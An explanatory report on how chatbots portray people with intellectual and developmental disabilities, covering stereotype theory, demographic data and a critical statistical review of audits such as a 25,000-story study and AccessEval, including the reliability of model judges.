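# How generative AI portrays people with intellectual and developmental disabilities: stereotypes, tone and default settings

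## Intellectual disability, its stereotypes and how chatbots produce text

Intellectual disability is a lifelong condition that limits reasoning, learning and everyday skills. Chatbots and other generative AI systems that produce text now describe people with the condition in stories, imitate them as characters and give them advice. Researchers have begun to test whether these outputs repeat old stereotypes. The field is small, and much of it concerns related conditions such as autism and cerebral palsy, or disability in general, so it matters which condition each result is about.

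### The conditions and the adults who have them

The usual definition of intellectual disability comes from a professional body, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). Its *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability* requires significant limits in intellectual functioning (an IQ score of around 70, or as high as 75, is one indication), significant limits in adaptive behavior, and onset before age 22. Adaptive behavior means the skills of daily life, such as handling money and time, getting on with others without becoming a victim, travelling, working, and looking after oneself. AAIDD also tells assessors to assume that limits often coexist with strengths, and that a person will function better with the right support over a sustained period. In Britain the condition is usually called learning disability.

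Developmental disability is the wider term, covering lifelong conditions that begin in childhood, including intellectual disability. Down syndrome, which results from an extra copy of chromosome 21, nearly always involves some degree of intellectual disability. Autism affects social communication and cerebral palsy affects movement, and either can occur with or without intellectual disability. Agencies often use IDD for the whole group, and its size depends on whom they include. RISP Data Bytes' *Prevalence of Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities in the U.S* (2024) put it at 8.56 million Americans in 2021, about a quarter of them adults. That count included adults with a developmental disability other than intellectual disability only if they had three or more substantial functional limitations.

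The lives of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities vary widely. National Core Indicators' *National Report 2024-25 Demographics* (2026) describes 30,888 adults who use state disability services in 38 American states and the District of Columbia. About 82% had a diagnosis of intellectual disability, 30% of autism, 15% of cerebral palsy and 7% of Down syndrome, and many had more than one diagnosis. Among the adults with an intellectual disability, 39% were recorded as having a mild disability and only 6% a profound one, while 17% had no level recorded. Four in five people communicated mainly by speech, and 14% mainly by gesture or body language. At home, 42% had somebody on site around the clock, while 23% had scheduled help less often than daily. About half had no legal guardian, and 28% were under full guardianship.

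Work varies just as much. In National Core Indicators' *National Report 2024-25 Employment* (2026), 17% of adults had a paid job in the community, but the figure was 35% in South Dakota and 6% in Hawaii and New Jersey. It also differs by housing, as the breakdown in National Core Indicators' *NCI-IDD In-Person Survey Data At-A-Glance* (2026) makes plain:

| Where the person lives | Share of adults | Has a paid community job | Wants one, among those without |
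|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's or relative's home | 49% | 18% | 49% |
| Group home | 29% | 11% | 47% |
| Own home or apartment | 16% | 30% | 36% |
| Host home or shared living | 4% | 19% | 42% |
| Institution | 3% | 5% | 34% |

These are only the people inside the service system. MACPAC's *Differences in Demographics and Access for Adults with IDD* (2025), from the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicaid, found that a third of adults with IDD in a national survey had only private insurance. Many of them probably never appear in state figures, and they may well need less support than those who do. The American pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. In Ireland, HRB's *National Ability Supports System (NASS)* (2026) counted 20,933 adults with an intellectual disability and recorded autism as an additional disability in only 12% of them.

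### Four stereotypes and why they are mixed

Studies of AI output look mostly for four stereotypes. One is the eternal child, an adult whom others describe or address as a child. Strangers often assume that adults with cerebral palsy in the UK and Ireland have a learning disability, and treat them this way even when they are wrong. In *The experience of cerebral palsy stigma amongst adults*, a woman in her fifties reported that people "speak to you like a toddler" and think they have to make decisions for her.

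Stereotypes of people with intellectual disability usually combine dependence with constant cheerfulness. Schell, Kleen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre‐service teachers' explicit and implicit stereotypes towards pupils*, asked 76 German trainee teachers how most people see pupils with Down syndrome. On a scale from 1 to 6, the trainees rated "warm-hearted" at 5.1, "dependent" at 4.9 and "stupid" at 4.1. These ratings describe a shared image and may not match the trainees' own opinions. In the review *‘Disabled joy is resistance’*, Jones (2025), a disabled social psychologist, reports that people with intellectual disability in general are stereotyped in much the same way, as needing help, friendly and unintelligent.

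The last image is the inspiring example, someone a writer admires for doing something ordinary, such as taking a bus to work. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models represent disability in general, uses the broader term "positive idealization" for portraits that erase individuality by including only flattering traits.

Three of these four images contain something nice, which plain dislike would not explain. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) offered an explanation that most later work builds on. When people meet a stranger, they judge whether the stranger means well (warmth) and is able to act on those intentions (competence). Groups that do not compete with the majority are seen as warm, and groups with high status are seen as competent, so a group can easily be seen as one without the other. People admire groups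 they see as both warm and competent, feel contempt for those they see as neither, envy those they see as competent but cold, and pity those they see as warm but incompetent. In-Mind's *Social Judgment* lists mentally disabled people in the United States among the pitied groups, along with older people and physically disabled people.

Pity affects how people treat a group. *The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) reports two correlational studies with 616 people and two experiments with 350. Perceived warmth was linked to active treatment, meaning that people help groups they see as warm and refrain from harassing them. Perceived competence was linked to passive treatment, meaning whether people associate with a group or neglect it. A pitied group, seen as warm but not competent, therefore gets both help and neglect. For example, neighbours may carry a man's shopping but never ask his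 opinion of a new bus route. Paternalism, which means overriding a person's choices for their supposed good, fits this pattern because deciding for someone who seems lovable but unable to judge looks like kindness.

On this account, the flattering half of the stereotype is partly responsible for the harm. Fiske and colleagues argue that the presumed incompetence justifies a group's low position, while the praise for warmth encourages the group to accept it. People can give this praise and still be disrespectful. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people called children with Down syndrome pleasant and cooperative but hesitated to have them in regular classrooms.

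Applying the theory to intellectual disability requires care. Jones warns that studies reporting the "warm but incompetent" stereotype mainly asked about wheelchair users, whom researchers then treated as representative of all disabled people. The warmth may also be superficial. According to *Implicit theories concerning the intelligence of individuals with Down syndrome*, people usually express positive judgments openly, while indirect measures show negative associations. Stereotypes of autistic people are different. *As warm as competent, really?* reviews studies in which participants rated autistic people either as warmer than competent or as equally warm and competent, and the German trainees described the common picture of autistic pupils as gifted and socially inept. An audit that finds no stereotyping of autistic people in a chatbot's output therefore hasn't tested for stereotypes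 of people with intellectual disabilities.

### When is a portrayal inaccurate?

It is hard to say whether the stereotypes are simply false. A Macmillan social psychology textbook describes Gordon Allport's "kernel of truth" hypothesis, that some stereotypes start from a real difference between group averages, which people then exaggerate and apply to everyone in the group. Dependence may be an example, since limits in everyday skills are part of the definition of intellectual disability and a great many adults have daily support. Both people and chatbots can mislead readers by inventing dependence or by leaving out a real need for support.

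Wu and colleagues showed computer-generated characters with Down syndrome to ten family caregivers and professionals. One participant thought "Customer Service Professional" and "Waiter" were unrealistic occupations for most people with the condition, and another said that a good majority of the young people she knew would go to day programs rather than into employment. Participants also found the characters too pleasant, with no bad days and no struggles. The objections to the jobs may have been a little strict, since 22% of adults with paid community jobs in the National Core Indicators data work in food preparation or service. But that figure covers every kind of developmental disability, and it includes jobs other than waiting tables, such as washing dishes.

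Survey figures are not a clean standard either, because they reflect how society treats people as well as what people can do. Ability alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold gap in employment between states, even though states differ in whom they serve. National Core Indicators also reports that only about one in four adults chose where they live, or with whom. A story in which relatives decide where a woman with an intellectual disability will live therefore matches the statistics, but it presents her lack of choice as a fact about her when it is partly due to housing services.

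One precaution is to assess support separately from agency, meaning whether the character decides and acts or other people decide for them. A character may need help with money every day and still choose what to spend it on. A second precaution is to judge many outputs together. A single character who lives with her parents is not an error. But about half of adult service users live with relatives, so if all of a hundred characters do, the outputs show less variety than the group has. The same would be true if all hundred had their own apartments.

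### How a chatbot arrives at its words

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It computes these probabilities using internal numbers that start out arbitrary. In training, the model predicts each next word in passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the program can write by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the computation.

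If "has Down syndrome" often appears near "lights up every room" in a model's training text, the model becomes likely to continue the first phrase with the second, without anyone writing a rule about disability. This explains why, as *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) observes, language models often reflect the attitudes, including implicit ones, of the society whose text they learn from. Parents, charities and clinicians have probably written far more of that text than people with intellectual disabilities have.

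Developers then train the model further to answer questions helpfully and without giving offence. People, or other models that follow written guidelines, grade sample answers, and the algorithm shifts the model toward answers like the ones that scored well. Graders can easily catch a slur because it appears in a single answer, but a pattern is visible only across many answers (one audit of the problem compared 25,000 stories). If a model gives the disabled character a kindly helper in nearly every story, a grader who reads one story at a time has nothing to object to, and may even prefer the sweetest version. This is an inference from how the procedure works, but it would explain why insults can disappear while condescension stays.

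*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* reviews several studies that found that a disability-related term can be enough to make a model rate a sentence as more negative or "toxic". A filter that relied on such ratings to block abuse would also remove ordinary talk about disabled people's lives.

System prompts and personas also shape what a finished chatbot writes. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a company deploying the chatbot, places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model processes it together with the user's words, so it changes which continuations are likely. A persona is a fictional person whom somebody asks the model to describe or play, such as Tom, who is 34, has Down syndrome and works in a garden centre. Product designers use personas to think about customers they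 have not met. The description of Tom leaves out nearly everything about him, so the model fills the gaps with probable details.

### Kinds of tone and kinds of default

In this research, "tone" can refer to how a narrator describes someone, how a simulated person speaks, or how a chatbot addresses a disabled user. A narrator might write, "Everybody at the bakery adored sweet Daniel, who had a hug for each customer." A persona of Daniel, asked about his job, might reply that every single day is the best day ever. When a woman mentions her intellectual disability and asks how to open a bank account, a chatbot might reply that banks are tricky and that a grown-up could help her.

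Of these, the manner of address is the hardest to judge for intellectual disability. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) examines technical questions in which the user first mentions, for instance, using a screen reader. It defines "epistemic infantilization" as a loss of technical depth that follows from the disclosure when the user has not asked for a simpler answer. That loss is plainly a mistake when the user is a blind mathematician, but a user with an intellectual disability may want short sentences and common words, and a simpler answer can then be helpful. Even so, a chatbot can use plain wording without leaving out information or telling an adult to ask a grown-up for help.

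A default setting is what a system does when the user specifies nothing. It may come from a menu, as when a character-building tool offers only "student" and "volunteer" as occupations once the user has ticked Down syndrome. It may come from a hidden instruction, as when a museum's system prompt tells its chatbot to be extra encouraging with any visitor who mentions a disability. It may also come from the model alone. For example, a user might request a story about the weekend of Maya, who has an intellectual disability, and get one that opens with Maya's mother planning it, though the request mentioned no mother. An engineer can quickly rewrite a menu or an instruction, but the assumption about Maya's mother is harder to change because it is spread across the model's internal numbers rather than written in a line of text.

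### Harm through portrayal and harm through denial

Researchers distinguish representational harm, the damage done by a demeaning depiction, from allocative harm, the loss of a job, a loan or a service. One does not automatically lead to the other, but there is some evidence of a connection among human professionals. In a study published in 2025, Friedman, research director of the disability organisation CQL, tested the implicit attitudes of 784 health care workers to disability and race. Those with a stronger implicit preference for nondisabled people were more likely to believe that people with IDD are more difficult patients. The study did not measure how the workers treated patients. *Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with disabilities*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, reports that stigmatising attitudes among care providers can lower the quality of support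 for people with intellectual disabilities.

As far as anyone knows, none of those workers got their attitudes from a chatbot. A condescending story could lead to a refused service only if readers absorbed its view of disabled people and later acted on it, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The link is much more direct when the model itself evaluates people. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* recounts an experiment in which ChatGPT evaluated two résumés that were identical except for disability-related content in one of them. ChatGPT often added overly positive remarks about the candidate with the disability content and subtly played down that candidate's experience.

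## An audit of 25,000 stories about people with and without intellectual disability

The most direct evidence on how chatbots portray people with intellectual disabilities comes from *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*. Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026) had five AI models write 25,000 short stories and compared the characters with and without an intellectual disability. Special Olympics, which runs sports programmes for people with intellectual disabilities, led the study with Oregon State University, and the peer-reviewed paper appeared in the *Disability and Health Journal* in May 2026. Because Special Olympics exists to end discrimination against people with intellectual disabilities, the study's headline number deserves a close look.

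### How the researchers made and scored the stories

The researchers started from ordinary situations such as crossing a street, playing a sport, going to a store and working at a job, according to *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*, Disability Scoop's news report on the study. Half of the stories were about somebody with an intellectual disability, and the other half were about somebody with no stated diagnosis. The comparison works like paired prompts, two requests that are identical except that one mentions a disability. For example, one request might ask for a story about a man who goes to a store, and the other for a story about a man with an intellectual disability who goes to a store. If a sister holds the shopping list in most of the second set of stories and hardly ever in the first, the mention of the disability must have caused the difference.

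A single pair of stories would prove very little, because models generate text partly at random and produce a different story each time. Comparing many stories averages out this variation. If the five models wrote equal shares, each produced 5,000 stories, 2,500 about people with intellectual disability and 2,500 about people without it.

Reading 25,000 stories at two minutes each would take one person about five months of full-time work. The researchers instead gave the job to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that had also written some of the stories. According to Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026), a press release about the study, they used it to look for patterns such as portraying people as dependent, childlike or in need of help. Disability Scoop describes the scorer as a separate AI instance, which presumably means a fresh session with no record of the writing, but it was still the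 same model with the same learned associations.

### What they found

In all five models, the stories differed in the direction that the old stereotypes would predict. Special Olympics and Disability Scoop report these differences:

| Feature | Stories about people with intellectual disabilities, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Paternalism | More often paternalistic in tone, "in some cases" over 100 times more likely |
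| Infantilization | More often treated the person like a child |
| Supervision | More supervision and more reliance on help |
| Decision-making | Less autonomy and less part in decisions |
| Age | Younger characters, even when nothing indicated an age |
| Inspiration framing | More often made the person a source of inspiration, even for everyday tasks |
| Hesitation to include | More reluctance to include the person |
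| Negative perception | More negative views of the person |

Paternalism is the only difference reported with a figure, so it is hard to tell how large the others were. Special Olympics writes that the stories "sometimes" had a negative tone, while Disability Scoop writes that they "frequently" included a negative perception. Neither gives separate figures for each model, so "consistent across all five models" could mean five similar gaps, or four small gaps and one very large one.

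Some of these differences would be faults however small they were. A narrator is wrong to treat a grown man as a child or to find his trip to the store inspiring, whatever his diagnosis. It is less clear whether the difference in supervision is a fault. Special Olympics objects that many people with intellectual disabilities live independently and need no caregiver to make decisions. That is true, but many others have daily support, so equal supervision in both sets of stories would also be inaccurate. Comparing the two sets shows how mentioning a disability changes the stories, but not how much supervision would be realistic.

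Age differences are also hard to interpret. Special Olympics points out that its athletes range in age from 8 to 80. But most Americans with intellectual and developmental disabilities are children, so a young character in a story about playing a sport may not be a mistake. The same age difference would be much harder to justify in a story about working at a job.

Hesitation to include has a different problem. Imagine a story in which a football team is reluctant to let a new player join, and the narrator plainly thinks the team is behaving badly. The story contains hesitation, but it doesn't endorse it. A count of stories with hesitation in them would treat this one just like a story whose narrator shares the team's doubts. (It might still be a tired plot if a model used it every time.)

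### What "over 100 times more likely" means

The 100-fold ratio alone doesn't show how often the models condescended. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes 1,000 stories about people with intellectual disabilities and 1,000 comparison stories. If 100 of the first group (10%) and one of the second (0.1%) are paternalistic, the ratio is 100, yet 900 of the stories about people with intellectual disabilities have no such tone. The ratio would also be 100 if the shares were 90% and 0.9%, but then 900 of the stories about people with intellectual disabilities would be paternalistic.

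Writers rarely take a paternalistic tone towards an adult character they know nothing unusual about, so the ratio can be huge mainly because its denominator is close to zero. If the claim compares shares, at most 1% of the comparison stories in those cases were paternalistic, since the other share can't exceed 100%.

The claim may be based on an odds ratio rather than a ratio of shares. Statistical methods for yes-or-no outcomes often produce odds ratios, and people often misread them as ratios of shares. Odds are the number of stories with a feature divided by the number without it. In the first example, the odds are 100 to 900, or 0.111, for one group and 1 to 999, or about 0.001, for the other, so the odds ratio is 111. That is fairly close to the ratio of shares, which is 100, because the feature is uncommon in both groups. The two measures differ more when a feature is common. *Potential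 Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of treated patients and 70% of patients on placebo survive. The odds ratio is 2.4, but treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. As a rule of thumb, the odds ratio approximates the ratio of shares well when the outcome is rarer than about 10%.

Each of these invented results would allow somebody to write "100 times" or thereabouts:

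| Paternalistic, no diagnosis | Paternalistic, intellectual disability | Ratio of shares | Odds ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 111 | 9.9 |
| 0.9% | 90% | 100 | 991 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 51% | 51 | 103 | 50 |
| 50% | 99.1% | 2 | 110 | 49.1 |

Readers could calculate everything else in the row from the two shares, but they can't calculate the shares from the ratio alone.

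Small baselines also make ratios unstable. Suppose 250 of a model's 2,500 stories about people with intellectual disabilities are paternalistic. If three of the 2,500 comparison stories are too, the ratio is 83. With two it is 125, and with one it is 250, so reclassifying a single story can double the ratio. With none, the ratio is undefined. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* warns that the usual estimate can be far too high or too low when events are rare, even in a large study. It discusses a heart study with an odds ratio of 7.83 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 52.53.

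The words "in some cases" also matter, because five models and four situations would yield 20 ratios for paternalism alone, and the largest of 20 noisy ratios is probably an overestimate. Other audits of this type also report very large ratios. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), which examined race and gender in generated stories, reports that Claude 2.0 was 1,308.6 times more likely to put Latino male students in a subordinate position.

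The gap is still real, because the difference between 100 paternalistic stories in a thousand and one in a thousand is far larger than chance would produce. But "over 100 times" is a poor guide to what someone who asks a chatbot for one story is likely to get.

### Is the effect about intellectual disability or any disability?

The comparison stories name no diagnosis, so the design can't separate the effect of intellectual disability from that of disability in general, or rule out that part of the effect comes from mentioning any unusual trait. A writer told that a character is left-handed will probably work it into the story, perhaps with an awkward pair of scissors, because the detail would otherwise seem pointless. Models learned from stories by such writers. When a one-line request says that the man going to the store has an intellectual disability, the model is likely to build the plot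 around the disability, and the easiest way to do that is to have him struggle and somebody help.

More comparison groups would show how much of the gap is specific to intellectual disability. Suppose another person supervises the character in 2% of stories with no diagnosis, 4% of stories about a left-handed man, 20% of stories about a man who uses a wheelchair and 45% of stories about a man with an intellectual disability. The total gap would be 43 points, but only 25 of them would be specific to intellectual disability as opposed to wheelchair use. If the wheelchair figure were also 45%, the study would have found a real bias but described it too narrowly, because the bias would also apply to wheelchair users.

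Other research makes it very unlikely that the whole effect is specific to intellectual disability. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) report infantilization of job candidates who are blind, are autistic or have cerebral palsy. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* used a comparison much like the story audit's but did not include intellectual disability. Three models wrote social media posts as "a person" and as people with conditions such as autism, blindness and cerebral palsy. They wrote disproportionately about topics such as careers and entertainment when posting as the person with no stated disability.

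*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison between disabilities. The researchers had GPT-4o write a story of five to eight sentences for each of seven groups, about someone doing a job or completing a task. Then 110 disabled people each marked ableist sentences in the story about their own group. The story about intellectual or learning disability received 48 of the 210 marks, the most of any. Reduced mobility was close behind with 44, while autism received 22 and mental health conditions 16.

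This ranking is weak evidence. Each group had only one story, and the researchers had kept generating stories until at least two of three pilot readers found ableism in them. The category also combines intellectual disability with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, so probably very few had an intellectual disability.

Slight evidence suggests that tone in particular depends on the type of disability. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* studied answers to users rather than stories, and found that mentioning autism, ADHD or dyslexia made the tone more patronizing than mentioning a sensory or motor disability did, but reduced technical content about as much. The difference in tone was small, and some of the prompts about cognitive conditions mentioned a preference for plain language, so the researchers call the finding exploratory. Still, a reasonable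 guess is that some of the condescension in the stories would occur with any disability, and that there is more of it when people associate the disability with thinking.

### Can a model judge condescension?

A model judge is fast and cheap. It can score all 25,000 stories under the same instructions, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat the scoring. Model judges sometimes agree well with people. *AccessEval* (2025), an audit of disability bias in chatbot answers, found weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.87 between its model judges and human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In the second half of their study, Smith and colleagues showed over a hundred disabled people two sets of notes on ableism in the stories, one by GPT-4o and one based on notes by disabled people. Participants agreed with both about equally, at 72.3% on average. More preferred GPT-4o's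 notes overall (43.9% against 23.4%), apparently because those notes were clearer and better organised.

GPT-4-Turbo, the judge in the story audit, was one of four models tested in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), which had the models and 130 disabled people rate 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4-Turbo gave the ableist comments an average ableism score of 7.73, and the disabled raters gave them 7.15, a difference that was not statistically significant. But its toxicity ratings were lower than people's on average, and across the ableist comments they tracked human ratings less closely than any of the other three models' did.

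Disabled raters gave the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4-Turbo gave it 3.80. This is especially worrying because the story audit needed to detect this kind of kindly condescension. If GPT-4-Turbo failed to detect it in stories too, the true gap is larger than the one the audit measured. The human raters had conditions such as cerebral palsy, autism, blindness and dyslexia, and the paper lists none with an intellectual disability.

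#### How a judge's mistakes change the ratio

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how errors distort a count. Applied to stories, let θ be the true share that is paternalistic. The judge catches a fraction q₁ of those stories, and it correctly clears a fraction q₀ of the rest. The share that it flags is then

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

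The second part of the sum, the false alarms, is larger than the first when the feature is rare. If the true shares are again 0.1% and 10%, and the judge catches 90% of paternalistic stories and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 2.1% of the comparison stories and 10.8% of the stories about people with intellectual disabilities. The measured ratio will then be about 5, although the true ratio is 100.

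So a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sides shrinks the ratio, which makes such errors a poor explanation for a figure above 100. A much better explanation is a judge that wrongly flags stories on one side more often. For example, it might wrongly flag 0.1% of the stories without a diagnosis but 10% of those that mention an intellectual disability, because its training text links such stories with paternalism. Even if no story on either side were really paternalistic, the measured ratio would again be 100.

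People can correct for mistakes by labelling a sample of stories themselves and using it to estimate q₁ and q₀. The corrected share is (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), which turns the 2.1% and 10.8% in the example back into 0.1% and 10%. But they would need a separate sample for each group of stories. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. In one subject, the judges graded one model much more accurately than the other, and a correction that assumed equal accuracy produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

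#### Would the diagnosis itself sway the judge?

GPT-4-Turbo could presumably see the diagnosis in any story that mentioned it. Labels can affect model judges even when they should be irrelevant. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave judges identical texts under different filenames and found a small but detectable shift in their scores. The texts were mostly academic, and a filename is a much weaker signal than a diagnosis. *Rating the Raters* (2026) addresses a closer problem, with a statistical method that estimates how much each model's threshold for calling a comment hateful varies with the group the comment targets.

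The story audit would allow a simple version of this test. Researchers could insert the words "who has an intellectual disability" after the character's name in a few hundred comparison stories, change nothing else and have GPT-4-Turbo score them again. If it rated many more of them as paternalistic, the label would be affecting its scores. Some of the new flags could still be justified, because a diagnosis can change what a sentence means. "Everyone clapped when Ben reached the other side of the street" is strange if Ben has no diagnosis, but demeaning if he has an intellectual disability. Human readers would have to decide which flags were justified.

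#### Does it matter that GPT-4-Turbo judged its own stories?

Having a model judge its own stories looks like a conflict of interest. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) measures self-evaluation bias by subtracting the other judges' average score from the score a model gives itself. If GPT-4-Turbo rated its own stories 2 out of 5 for condescension and four other judges averaged 3, its bias would be −1.

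Any leniency by GPT-4-Turbo in scoring its own stories probably matters less for the main finding than it seems. The model wrote stories about people with and without intellectual disability, so if it scored all of its own stories leniently, much of the effect would cancel out. The effect on a ranking of the five models would be far larger, since GPT-4-Turbo could come out looking better than the others. Even in a fresh session, a model that treats a kindly helper as normal when writing stories may also do so when scoring them, including stories by other models.

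#### Who checked the judge?

Neither Special Olympics nor Disability Scoop says whether anyone checked GPT-4-Turbo's scores against those of human readers, or whether people with intellectual disabilities scored stories or helped choose the features. Special Olympics quotes several athletes' reactions to the finished results.

Human readers' judgments would be an imperfect standard, because readers disagree. In Smith and colleagues' study, people who read the story about intellectual or learning disability agreed with each other more than any other group did, but their kappa was only about 0.40. Judgments also vary with background. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in India gave ableist comments an average of 6.98 for ableism, against 6.47 from disabled people in the United States, though some Indian participants also saw certain comments as sincere encouragement. It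 therefore matters whose judgment the model is meant to match. People with intellectual disabilities might object to things that neither a model nor a graduate would notice, or they might like a helpful sister in a story more than researchers expect.

### The age of the models

GPT-4-Turbo is the only model that Special Olympics identifies by version. OpenAI introduced it in November 2023, so it was three years old in December 2026. Disability Scoop adds the names ChatGPT and Claude, but both cover many successive models. (GPT-4-Turbo was itself one of the models behind ChatGPT, so that may not even be an extra name.)

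Nobody seems to have repeated the story test on newer models, and the results may not carry over. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than their predecessors, probably because developers had tried to remove bias. A similar change since GPT-4-Turbo could have reduced the hesitation and negative perception in the stories but left the inspiration framing unchanged or even strengthened it.

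*I Am Not a Kiddo!* provides the closest evidence on newer systems, from a small exploratory test of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. Their answers still had less technical depth when the user mentioned a disability. This makes it less likely that the underlying tendency has disappeared, but the test included no stories and no users with an intellectual disability.

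## Audits of answers, hiring conversations and word associations

Other audits cover more models and a wider range of conditions than the story study, but most leave out intellectual disability or merge it with other diagnoses. They examine answers to everyday questions, invented conversations between hiring managers, links between words inside a model, and multiple-choice answers about stereotypes.

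### Answers to everyday questions

*AccessEval* tested how a model's answer changes when the question mentions a disability. The researchers, from the software company Oracle, used GPT-4o to help produce 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. They made nine more versions of each question, each naming a different type of disability, and put all 2,340 questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama.

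The audit's closest category to intellectual disability is "genetic and developmental disorders". In one prompt, "How do I start a successful podcast?" becomes a question from "a creator with Genetic and Developmental Disorders". Hardly anyone would describe themselves this way, and the label doesn't specify whether the podcaster has Down syndrome or haemophilia. Intellectual disability could also fall under the audit's "learning disorders" or "sensory and cognitive disorders", so none of the results is about intellectual disability alone.

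The researchers scored every answer in three ways. VADER is a program that rates how positive or negative a text's words are. Regard is a classifier that estimates how favourably a text portrays people. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, also gave each answer up to ten points for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. The table shows how often the answer to the disability version scored worse than the answer to its neutral partner, averaged over the 21 models:

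| Disability named in the question | Portrayal (Regard) | Sentiment (VADER) | Quality (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic and developmental | 54% | 51% | 41% |
| Learning | 59% | 49% | 37% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 52% | 56% | 36% |
| Hearing | 61% | 67% | 42% |
| Speech | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Mobility | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Average of all nine types | 56% | 55% | 40% |

Genetic and developmental disorders scored close to the average on all three measures. Hearing, speech and mobility disabilities scored worse, mainly on sentiment, where the gap was 9 to 16 percentage points. Only speech disabilities stood out on quality.

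The averages hide differences between models. For GPT-4o and Cohere's Command A, answers about genetic and developmental disorders lost quality more often than answers about any other type (53% and 60% of pairs), and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet they ranked second (31%). Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, lost quality far more often on speech (65%) and hearing (62%) than on genetic and developmental disorders (44%). GPT-4o's nine figures are all between 45% and 53%, so its ranking could easily be due to chance. Still, an average over many small models may understate how often the larger commercial ones lost quality on developmental disability.

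### What counts as a worse answer

*AccessEval* computes each percentage with this formula, where M is one of the three scores and N is the number of pairs:

Δ = (number of pairs in which M(neutral) − M(disability) ≥ 0.05 × M(neutral)) / N

If the neutral answer scores 0.80, the disability answer counts as worse when it scores 0.76 or less. Δ therefore measures how often scores fall, not how far, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 counts the same as a fall from 0.80 to −0.80. The paper wrongly describes answers about hearing impairments as over 67% more negative, but 67% is the share of pairs in which sentiment fell.

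Some scores would fall even if disability had no effect on the models' answers. Suppose a model answers each of 100 neutral questions twice, and in 10 pairs the scores are within 5% of each other. In the other 90, the second answer would score worse about half the time, so Δ would be about 45% without any bias. If more pairs had similar scores, Δ would be lower.

Chance alone can't raise Δ much above 50%, since the second answer is as likely to be better as worse. The 67% for hearing is clearly higher, but the 51% for genetic and developmental disorders is much harder to interpret. If sentiment rose in most of the remaining pairs, the disability made almost no difference. If it rose in only 10% of pairs and hardly changed in the other 39%, the effect was substantial. Telling these cases apart requires the share of pairs in which sentiment rose.

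Comparing two neutral answers would also provide a useful baseline. The researchers set the models to vary their wording very little, so asking the same question twice would produce an unrealistically small difference. A fairer baseline would add an irrelevant detail to the second question, such as "as a creator who lives in Ohio".

The formula also fails when the neutral answer has negative sentiment. VADER scores run from −1 to 1. If the neutral answer scores −0.40, the threshold is 0.05 × −0.40 = −0.02. A disability answer that scores −0.39 then counts as worse, although it is slightly more positive. This probably affects few pairs, since advice about podcasts and emergency funds rarely scores below zero.

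The choice of 5% matters more. The researchers tried other thresholds on answers by Llama 3.1 8B:

| Minimum fall in score | Share of pairs that count as worse |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 12% |

The same answers could thus support a headline of 85% or of 12%. Most of the falls were small. (The paper describes these as the judge's quality scores, but its main results give 45% for the same model and judge at the 5% threshold, so it isn't clear what the check used.)

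An 85% share is also far more than would be expected by chance, so something did lower the scores. The paper's other statistical tests, which compare average quality scores instead of counting falls, also show lower averages for disability questions in all 21 models. These tests may overstate the precision of the results, because each neutral answer appears in nine pairs, and one unusually good answer can make the disability answer look worse in all nine. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of single pairs, after finding that nearly half of the variation in its main content score was between questions. But some of the differences in *AccessEval* are so large that they would probably remain after this correction.

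(That paper has its own difficulty with chance. Its measure of lost mathematical notation sets any gain to zero. If one answer has 20% less notation than its partner and another has 20% more, the average "loss" is 10%, although nothing was lost overall.)

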